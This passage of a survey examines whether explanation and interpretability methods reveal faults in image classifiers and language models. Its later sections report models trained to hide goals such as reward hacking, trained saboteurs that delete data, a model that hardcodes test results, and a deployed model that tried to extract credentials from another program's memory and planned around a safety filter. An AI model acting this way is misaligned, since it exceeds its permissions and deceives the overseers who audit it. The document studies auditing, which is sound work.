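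Storing activations can be just as difficult. At two bytes per number, the activations of one layer for a billion tokens take up 8.2 terabytes, and those of all 32 layers take up 262 terabytes. The developer can avoid storing them by rerunning the language model whenever training needs them, but this takes more computation.

Cross-layer transcoders are larger for the same number of features, because each feature needs separate output weights for every layer it contributes to. If the 10 million features of Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder were spread evenly over the model's 18 layers, each would need 10.5 sets of weights on average, including the one that reads the input. With 1,000 activations per token, the transcoder would have 105 billion weights.

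Once the autoencoder is trained, reading the features of one layer adds about 3% to the computation of a forward pass in the 8-billion-weight example. The ordinary model slows down only if the developer leaves the autoencoder running during use, for example to watch for a particular feature. The 3% then applies to every prediction.

A developer may not need to train an autoencoder, since some models, such as Gemma-2, already have them. But each autoencoder is made for one network and may fit badly after that network is retrained. The features also need descriptions. At one minute per feature, a person would take 35,000 hours to describe the 2.1 million features in the 32 dictionaries, so researchers often have another language model write the descriptions.

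### Labels and reading time

In a concept bottleneck model, the labels can cost more than the computation. With 112 attributes per photo, as in the bird experiment, 10,000 training photos need 1.12 million labels. TCAV needs far fewer, because it requires examples only for the concepts the developer wants to test.

Writing examples takes longer than labelling them. Zheng and Pamuksuz (2024) report in *SCENE* that people need four to five minutes to revise one text into a counterfactual, a version with small changes meant to alter the prediction. At that rate, 50,000 texts would take 3,300 to 4,200 hours. People also make systematic omissions, so the results would still be incomplete. *SCENE* uses BERT to replace important words instead, which is faster but adds another model that can make mistakes.

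Faster hardware doesn't reduce the time people spend reading heatmaps. If somebody spends five seconds on each, 50,000 heatmaps take 69 hours, about 1,000 times as long as LRP needs to compute them. Samek and colleagues describe Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which shortens the reading. It computes a heatmap for every image, blurs and rescales the heatmaps so that small differences don't matter, and groups similar ones together. A person can then look at a few examples from each group. With 20 groups and ten heatmaps from each, this takes about 17 minutes.

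### Scanning a dataset or checking a suspicion

The time each explanation takes limits how rare a fault a developer can find. For a 95% chance of catching a fault, a developer needs to check 299 random cases if it affects 1% of the data, and about 30,000 if it affects one case in 10,000. The table uses the speeds on VGG-16 for the first three methods and the court case timing for SHAP.

| Method | Fault in 1 of 100 cases | Fault in 1 of 10,000 cases |
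|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1.5 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | 52 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| Occlusion | 2.1 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| SHAP on a language model | 4.6 days | 1.3 years |

For the more common fault, the difference between LRP and occlusion hardly matters, because reading 299 heatmaps takes longer than computing them with either method. For the rarer fault, occlusion is still practical if run overnight. SHAP on a large language model is too slow to search for either fault unless the developer has many machines, so it is mainly useful for cases that already look wrong.

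A developer who examines only a classifier's mistakes can miss an important kind of fault, a shortcut that produces correct answers. The horse classifier labels watermarked horses correctly, so the developer will never look at the photos from which it learned the shortcut. They will notice the watermark only if the mistakes happen to include a watermarked photo of something else. A scan of the whole dataset also includes the correct answers.

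A sensible compromise is to scan everything with a fast method and use a slower one on the groups that look odd. For instance, the developer could run LRP on all 50,000 photos, find a group of 200 with high scores in one corner, then spend a few minutes using occlusion to check whether hiding that corner changes the prediction. The slower method can correct a false alarm from the scan, but it can't catch a fault that the scan missed, because the developer only runs it on the flagged photos. It is therefore worth running it on a few hundred random photos as well.

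## Which faults in image classifiers do explanations reveal?

Researchers can test whether explanations reveal faults by training a classifier with a known defect, explaining its predictions, and checking whether the defect shows in the explanations and whether people notice it. In the main experiments of this kind, heatmaps usually highlighted a background that predicted the label, but they did not reveal wrong labels in the training data. People rarely rejected a network for using a shortcut they had not been warned about.

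### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in the training data, the model and the test inputs, and compared 15 attribution methods. Seven use gradients, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Six change the rules of the backward pass, including guided backpropagation and two versions of LRP. The other two are LIME and Kernel SHAP. The researchers compared heatmaps mainly by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

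To create a shortcut, researchers edited photos of birds and dogs so that every bird appeared against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The trained network then classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. An ideal heatmap for this network would mark the whole background and leave the animal blank. Heatmaps from thirteen of the methods had a similarity of 0.44 to 0.70 to this ideal, but those from two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

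All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against another mask, which weights the ideal one by a heatmap of the empty background. This standard is lenient if each method's mask used its own heatmap, as seems likely. VarGrad, one of the two variants that had scored so badly before, scored highest, at 0.98. Most of the methods did mark the background, but the earlier, lower scores are a better guide to how clearly they marked it.

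Wrong labels were harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training photos, then compared heatmaps of the same photo from a network trained with its correct label and one trained with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer would see much the same heatmap either way. A heatmap shows where the evidence lies in a photo, and that place is the same whether a dog is labelled "dog" or "bird". Influence functions seem better suited to detecting wrong labels because they explain predictions by training examples. The researchers describe their first trials of influence functions as promising.

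They also ran pictures of clothing through networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits. With the plain gradient, the heatmaps had a similarity of 0.57 to 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothing, but the pixel rankings had almost no correlation. A person looking at the heatmaps might miss a mismatch that a program could detect by comparing the numbers.

Finally, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs with the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether they would recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

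| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the network trained with wrong labels, mostly because of its wrong predictions rather than the heatmaps. They did the same when the network had a reset top layer or was shown breeds missing from its training data. They were more divided over the network that relied on the background. Most said the heatmaps had not highlighted the part they expected, but some still recommended the network. Adebayo and colleagues caution that the task may have encouraged people to rely on the predictions, since most people can recognise dogs. A layperson shown X-rays could not check the predictions in this way.

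### Guided backpropagation and random weights

The remaining fault was a set of weights accidentally reset to random values. The researchers reset the top layer of a trained VGG-16, then the next one down, and so on. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and several related methods, including one version of LRP, hardly changed as the higher layers were reset, so a developer looking at them would not have noticed that the software had failed to load those layers.

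In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reset an ImageNet classifier in 17 stages, from the output down. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but those from guided backpropagation did not, even after the last stage. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, although the labels were no longer related to its shape. The paper compares such heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network.

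With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages of randomization, but the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline probably survives because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, which keeps the image visible whatever the gradients are.

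Guided backpropagation fails because it blocks negative gradients that should cancel out positive ones.

In a small example, four active neurons receive a patch of two pixels with the values 1 and 0. Two of the neurons have the input weights (1, 1) and two have (1, −1). In each pair, one neuron has a weight of 1 towards the "cat" score and the other has −1, and the signs are reversed for "dog". The true gradient is (0, 0) for both classes because the neurons in each pair cancel out. For each class, guided backpropagation drops the neuron in each pair with a weight of −1 towards that class's score, which leaves (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). This is the original patch multiplied by 2, and it is the same for "cat" and "dog".

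*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves a general version of this for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. A filter is active only if its weights point roughly towards the patch, so adding up many active filters, each multiplied by a positive number, gives something close to the patch. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, the paper estimates that about 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

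The proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks, but the paper's experiments suggest the same conclusion. For a photo of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation on a trained VGG-16 produced nearly the same heatmap for the network's top class as for randomly chosen classes.

### Disputes over the tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a heatmap of pure noise would pass the weight-resetting test. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two heatmaps, the similarity is

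$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = m \cdot \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c},$$

where $m$ compares the average values of the two patches, cov is their covariance, var is the variance of each, and $c$ is a constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of about zero, which makes the fraction very small. The test then registers a large change and passes the method. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so part of their good result may come from the noise itself.

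A faithful heatmap should also keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the class scores, whatever the upper layers do. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after resetting a single layer were clearly correlated, because skip connections carry the signal around that layer. A heatmap that stayed similar after such a reset would be correct.

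Whether an explanation method passes a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation passed this modified check. Researchers still use the original check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new design that explains its predictions by image patches.

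Deletion tests, such as pixel-flipping, rank the methods quite differently from weight-resetting tests. When Binder and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. This may be because blurring the outline of the main object harms almost any classifier, so a method that recovers sharp outlines can do well without showing what distinguishes one class from another. If so, a good deletion score doesn't contradict a failed weight-resetting test, and a developer should want a method to do reasonably well on both.

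Deletion tests ranked explanation methods inconsistently in work by Tomsett and colleagues, which the 2020 debugging paper cites. Another objection to these tests is that the network was not trained on images with parts removed. The paper also mentions a variant by Hooker and colleagues (2019) that addresses this objection by retraining the network on the altered images.

But retraining produces a new network, so the test can penalise a faithful heatmap. Suppose the horse classifier's heatmaps correctly mark the photographer's watermark. If a researcher deletes the marked pixels from all the photos and retrains, the new network will learn to recognise the animal, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The heatmaps would then score poorly because the new network didn't need the deleted pixels.

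### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in these experiments knew which fault they had planted. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know the fault. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dog breeds, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

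They tested each network by adding the signal to clean images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for every signal. The table gives the similarity scores for the tag on hand X-rays. The "ideal" is a heatmap that marks only the tag.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
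|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against the ideal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against sound network on clean images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps marked the tag for the faulty network, but they also marked it considerably for the sound network, which ignored the tag. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Guided backpropagation scored highest for both networks, as expected from a method that largely redraws the picture. The study didn't include occlusion, which would let a developer cover the tag and check whether the network's score falls.

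Clean images contain no tag for a heatmap to mark, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal the shortcut on such images. By their rule of thumb, scores between 0.2 and 0.4 mean only weak similarity, so three of the methods did produce different heatmaps for the two networks. However, a developer rarely has a sound copy of a faulty network to compare it with, and the difference wouldn't point to a tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred-background shortcut, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

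TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It missed the blur, and its scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal that the network relied on something else. When the network was faulty, more of the training images that influence functions ranked highest contained the signal, but a developer would have to suspect the signal already to know which test images to choose.

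The study also asked 200 people to rate dog breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. Half of them had trained a machine learning model, and only some received a warning about possible spurious signals.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
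| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty network. Without the warning, each type of explanation made people more doubtful, lowering the faulty network's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant drop. But a 3 means undecided, and the sound network also got a 3 when people saw influence functions.

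*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing how well all types of explanation detect unknown shortcuts, and argues more optimistically that some post-hoc methods may detect them.

### Clustering heatmaps

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), by Lapuschkin and colleagues, groups similar heatmaps, so the developer doesn't need to suspect a fault beforehand. The horse classifier's heatmaps are bright in the middle for photos it recognises by the animal and bright in one corner for photos it recognises by the watermark, so the two kinds form separate groups.

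The grouping uses spectral clustering. Let $W_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are similar and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that holds the number of heatmaps similar to each one. The matrix $L = D - W$ has one zero eigenvalue for every group with no links to the rest. With three linked "animal" heatmaps and two linked "watermark" heatmaps, $L$ has two zero eigenvalues, one for each group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the program looks for eigenvalues that are much smaller than the others.

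*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber et al., 2020) extended the method to datasets as large as ImageNet. Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. The clustering is automatic, but a person still has to decide whether a cluster reflects a fault.

Once the developer has found a watermark, they can delete the affected photos and retrain, but this also throws away good pictures of horses. Anders and colleagues therefore propose two alternatives. One is to add the watermark to training photos of every class and continue training, so that the watermark no longer predicts "horse".

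The other leaves the existing weights alone and inserts a layer that suppresses the watermark's signal. If $v$ is the direction of the watermark in the activations, scaled to length 1, a layer can do this by computing

$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v + (v \cdot \bar{a})\,v,$$

where $a$ is the activations for the current photo and $\bar{a}$ is their average over clean photos. Suppose the activations are (3, 4), the watermark's direction is (0, 1), and clean photos have an average of 1 in that direction. The new activations are (3, 1), as if there were no watermark. If the same direction also carries useful information, the layer removes that too.

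Anders and colleagues report that these repairs significantly reduced the networks' reliance on such artefacts. They tested the repairs on ImageNet, photos of faces, images of skin lesions, and digits with an artificial colour cue.

Clustering can split up a watermark that moves around, and it can also miss one that appears in every horse photo, because the heatmaps then form a single large group and nothing stands out. Anders and colleagues point out that natural artefacts almost always appear together with real evidence for the class, so these artefacts affect predictions less than a deliberately planted trigger and are harder to detect. The experiments with planted shortcuts may therefore overstate how sensitive explanations are on an ordinary network.

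### What attributions can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear methods, including popular ones such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can't reliably show whether a small change in a feature changes the output. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

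The problem appears even with one feature. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the output at the baseline is 0. A complete method must give the feature a score of $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Function between 0 and 1 | Behaviour near the input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 | Rising | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 | Falling | 1 |
| Rises to 1 at the halfway point, then stays there | Flat | 1 |
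| Falls to −1 at the halfway point, then rises to 0 | Rising | 0 |

A feature can score 1 whether the function is rising, falling or flat, and one that scores 0 may still have an effect.

The general theorem rests on two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the set of possible networks must be rich enough to contain functions like those in the table. Networks with ReLUs meet this condition if they are large enough. Then, for any rule that decides from the score whether the network responds to the feature,

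$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the probability of a "yes" when the network responds, and specificity is the probability of a "no" when it doesn't, both for the least favourable network. In this worst case, the score is no better than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for each.

Trained networks may be better behaved than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. However, the image tests changed only one pixel at a time, by at most a tenth of its range. They are weak evidence about how well explanations help a developer who suspects a watermark, because that developer wants to know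 about hundreds of pixels together.

The theorem also concerns the effect of a small change, which integrated gradients was not designed to predict. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a feature to get credit even where the function has become flat, as in the table's third row. The score correctly describes the change from the baseline, and the mistake is to read it as a forecast. If the developer instead asks what happens when a pixel turns black, and the baseline is black, the theorem doesn't apply because its assumption about the baseline no longer holds.

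People do make this mistake. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a criterion for admitting patients had no effect on the outcome.

Their alternative is to answer the question directly by running the network on many altered inputs. Suppose the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the input. To detect whether changes of up to $\delta$ in one feature can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$, $n$ random queries have a sensitivity of

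$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of finding the effect, so five queries find it 92% of the time. If $L$ is 10, the chance per query drops to 4%, and it takes 57 queries to reach 90%. The number grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten features with $L = 1$, the estimate is about 20,000 queries, which makes this a way to check a suspected watermark and not a way to search a whole photo.

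*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a different limit, on ranking strongly correlated features. Suppose the watermark always appears on the same kind of grass. One network may rely more on the watermark and another, equally accurate, more on the grass. To be faithful to each network, an explanation method has to rank the two features in opposite orders, so it can't also keep the ranking stable across networks unless it leaves the features tied. A developer who retrains a network and sees the ranking change therefore can't assume that the explanation method is at fault.

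### Which axis predicted success?

The explanation subject was the most useful of the five axes, but only for ruling methods out. Heatmaps, which explain single predictions, exposed a problem with the background, which was visible in each photo, but they did not expose a wrong label in the training set. Choosing a method with the right subject was not enough, since people who saw influential training images still couldn't tell a faulty network from a sound one.

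How much access a method needs to the network did little to predict which faults it revealed. In the 2020 tests, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which only query the network, matched the ideal background mask almost as well as the gradient did, with scores of 0.59 and 0.58 against 0.62. Kernel SHAP's much higher overhead therefore gave it no advantage on this fault. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM both use the network's internals, but randomizing the weights changed only Grad-CAM's explanations.

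Feature resolution didn't explain which faults the methods found either. Pixel heatmaps and TCAV's concepts both detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. All the methods in these experiments were post-hoc, so the results can't show whether architectural change helps. The best evidence on that comes from sparse decision layers, which exposed a fault in a text classifier.

Knowing what to look for affected the 2022 results more than any of the axes did. Clustering partly avoids the need to know this, but it can reveal an unexpected group only if the method's overhead is low enough to run it on every photo. The planted-fault tests didn't measure this effect of overhead.

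## Does access to internals help to find faults in language models?

Researchers can compare query-only tools with internal ones by planting a fault in a language model, giving auditors different tools and counting how often they find it. In one such test on 56 models, the best tools only queried the model. Internal tools helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but on average they slightly reduced how often auditors found the fault in models trained more strongly to conceal it.

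### A hidden goal

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a language model to pursue and conceal the goal of reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in whatever assigns them. Four teams who didn't know the goal investigated the model, and three found it.

The success of three teams out of four doesn't show which tools mattered, because the teams may have differed in skill and none could play again once its members knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from 2025, therefore replaced the people with an agent, a language model that investigates by itself. It could chat with the target model, search its training data and inspect its internals. A single run found the goal 13% of the time, often because the agent fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many runs raised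 this to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers had used the same game to develop it.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning, but these are different kinds of access. Someone with the horse classifier's training photos could notice the watermarks without examining the network, while someone with only the network's activations might find a watermark detector and not know where it came from. To measure the two effects separately, researchers would have to run the same agent with neither kind of access, with each alone, and with both.

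### Comparing tools on 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of internal access by leaving training data out of the comparison. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

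To plant each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in the model.

Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them to conceal it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on answers that reveal nothing. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalises answers that give the behaviour away. In a blog post on the same work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. After KTO, the figures were about 2% and 1%.

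The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one more tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 trials for every combination of target and tool.

Three of the query tools change how the auditor samples text:

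- Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer, such as "My secret is", and lets the target continue.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Text completion gives the target raw text to continue, without the usual chat format.

In the scaffolded version of each tool, a second language model writes many varied prompts, and the auditor receives all the results. Another query tool, Petri, runs long test conversations with the target and gives the auditor summaries of the most suspicious conversations.

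The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from an earlier layer to show which words those activations already make likely. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain words.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. To steer towards honesty, the program compares activations on honest and dishonest responses and adds the difference to the activations $h$ at one layer:

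$$h' = h + v, \qquad v = h_{\text{honest}} - h_{\text{dishonest}}.$$

If the honest activations are (3, 1) and the dishonest ones are (1, 2), subtracting the dishonest from the honest gives the vector $v$ = (2, −1). Steering adds $v$, which changes activations of (0, 4) to (2, 3).

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | Queries | 58.0 |
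| Scaffolded user sampling | Queries | 53.2 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Queries | 51.6 |
| None | Queries | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Queries | 34.5–35.0 |
| Petri summaries | Queries | 30.9 |
| Honesty steering | Internals | 22.3 |

None of the internal tools matched the three scaffolded ones overall. However, the scaffolded tools need more than chat access. If a server accepts only user messages and adds the chat format itself, an outside auditor can't prefill an answer or ask for raw text. The realistic figure for that auditor is closer to 35.5% than to 58%, even though all these methods count as query-only.

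### How the fault was trained in

The averages hide large differences between the four groups of models.

| Behaviour planted with | Concealment trained with | Internal tools, average change from chat alone | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points | Found 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points | Found 82.6% |
| Conversations | SFT | Less than 1 point | Modest gain over chat |
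| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat |

In the first group, honesty steering lowered the average for internal tools. It scored 11 points below chat alone, so the other four internal tools must have averaged about 51%, against 40.2% for chat alone. Activation oracles and a second type of steering did best. This second type uses the difference between the model's activations after an opening that invites a confession and its activations after an ordinary opening.

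Scaffolded text completion leads almost entirely because of its results on the models trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so an overall rate of 58.0% implies about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The tool does better on the document-trained models because the researchers trained them to continue documents that describe the hidden behaviour, and text completion also has them continue a document. It probably recovers something close to the training data, so it is less impressive as a way of finding faults that nobody wrote documents about.

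In the hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and the average success rate was 22.2%.

### Faults that the input doesn't trigger

An internal tool's usefulness also depends on what the model is doing when the tool reads its activations. One model argued against regulating AI when users discussed specific laws. In the version trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, the auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight using sparse autoencoders, whose features for AI governance and regulation led the auditor to ask about those subjects. The auditor found it in 14 runs using activation oracles, and in 15 each using scaffolded prefilling and text completion.

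Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the auditor find this. Most of these tools read activations from 50 general prompts, which probably never triggered the favouritism. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the auditor tried that identity and compared the replies. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations, both with SFT.

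Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar limit. They trained models to keep one of three kinds of secret: a word the model gives hints about, an encoded instruction it follows, or the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret with help from one technique at a time.

To choose which sparse autoencoder features to show the guesser, they scored each feature by

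$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \,\log\frac{1}{d_f},$$

where $\bar{a}_f$ is the feature's average activation at the selected positions and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. A feature with an average of 2 that is active 1% of the time scores $2 \times \ln 100 = 9.2$. One with an average of 4 that is active half the time scores only 2.8, because it says little about this prompt in particular.

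Internal techniques improved the guesses in most tests. The same information from the original, untrained models generally did not help, so the signal came from the secret. But when the guesser asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, and internal techniques did worse. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, in which case the activations may not contain it.

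Almost every technique, including prefilling, failed to reveal the secret word when the guesser asked for it directly. Training had strongly suppressed that one English word, and prefilling worked notably better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

An auditor can miss a fault even when a tool finds evidence of it. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one model to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which points towards the fault. The auditor responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the fault.

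Query tools had the same problem. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the auditor never used it. With Petri's summaries, the auditor detected the model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it detected a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60, because it followed up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring. Honesty steering made the model confess to faults it didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

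The benchmark therefore measures how well a tool works for one particular auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the advantage of scaffolding may shrink as auditors become more capable. A better auditor might also do more with a list of features, so the results are weak evidence that internals contain nothing useful.

Probes also use a model's internals, though AuditBench doesn't include them. A probe is a classifier trained on activations, like the one TCAV uses to find a concept's direction. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes detected when a model with a planted trigger was about to misbehave. Training a probe requires examples of what it should detect, so probes suit faults the auditor already suspects.

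### Internal features in a developer's own audit

Developers also use access to internals to investigate faults that nobody planted. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task. Staff had seen earlier versions do this in ordinary use. In one case, a user asked for a signed code change, but the model had no signing credentials. When the user insisted, it searched the file system for credentials and then tried to extract them from another program's memory.

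According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a sparse autoencoder feature for security risks and data leaks became active early in this search and grew stronger during the attempt on the memory. In another case, a safety filter blocked a dangerous permission setting, and the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for evasion and secrecy became active even though the text mentioned neither.

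A second internal tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model represented this workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the bypassing of a check, not a judgement that bypassing it was wrong. It also warns that the tool's descriptions can contain invented details. A developer with only one of these tools could easily have interpreted the behaviour as more sinister or more innocent.

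To look for causes, Anthropic cut transcripts off just before a destructive action, steered the model and let it continue. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while those for negative emotions or rigorous thinking made them less likely. Features for rule-breaking sometimes promoted the action and sometimes led to caution. Steering thus helped explain a fault that ordinary use had already revealed.

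Anthropic came closer to discovering problems through internal features when it used them to choose which training transcripts to read. A program flagged transcripts in which a feature for something like deception or reward hacking reached the top 1% of its usual range. Another program grouped these transcripts and discarded harmless groups, such as fiction. Staff then read the most worrying ones.

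One of these transcripts had activated a feature for guilt. The model was supposed to delete some files, but a bug in the training scenario had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. Anyone who read the transcript could have noticed this, but the feature picked it out of a large collection. A few published successes can't show how many problems the features missed, or whether a program that only read the text would have flagged the same transcripts.

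Anthropic also combined internal and behavioural evidence for models before and after this one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a generally available model, lists activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the tools used, and reports behavioural evidence that the model sometimes took risky actions without permission. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still took reckless actions in behavioural tests, and that internal analysis indicated the model was aware that they were transgressive.

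### How much access should auditors have?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that outside auditors need more than the ability to query a model. A model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 10,000, an audit of 2,100 random conversations has only a 19% chance of including it. With queries alone, auditors also can't separate a model from the filters around it, so a filter may hide the model's faults. And a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing its reasoning.

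Auditors with access to a model's weights can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or train the model further to see whether it has a dormant harmful ability. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, code and training data, which can show where a fault came from. Developers who fear leaks can run the auditor's computations on their own machines and return the results, so the auditor doesn't need a copy of the weights.

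*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit requires at least query access. Queries work on any model, carry fewer risks than stronger access, and show how the system would behave in practice. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than one might expect.

In an experiment at Anthropic, questioning models helped to identify those trained as saboteurs. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with each of two harmless ones. Using the results, a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs classified all five correctly within two hours.

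The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost among thousands of conversations, many of them odd for unrelated reasons. Reading those conversations more carefully would have helped more than better access to the models' internals.

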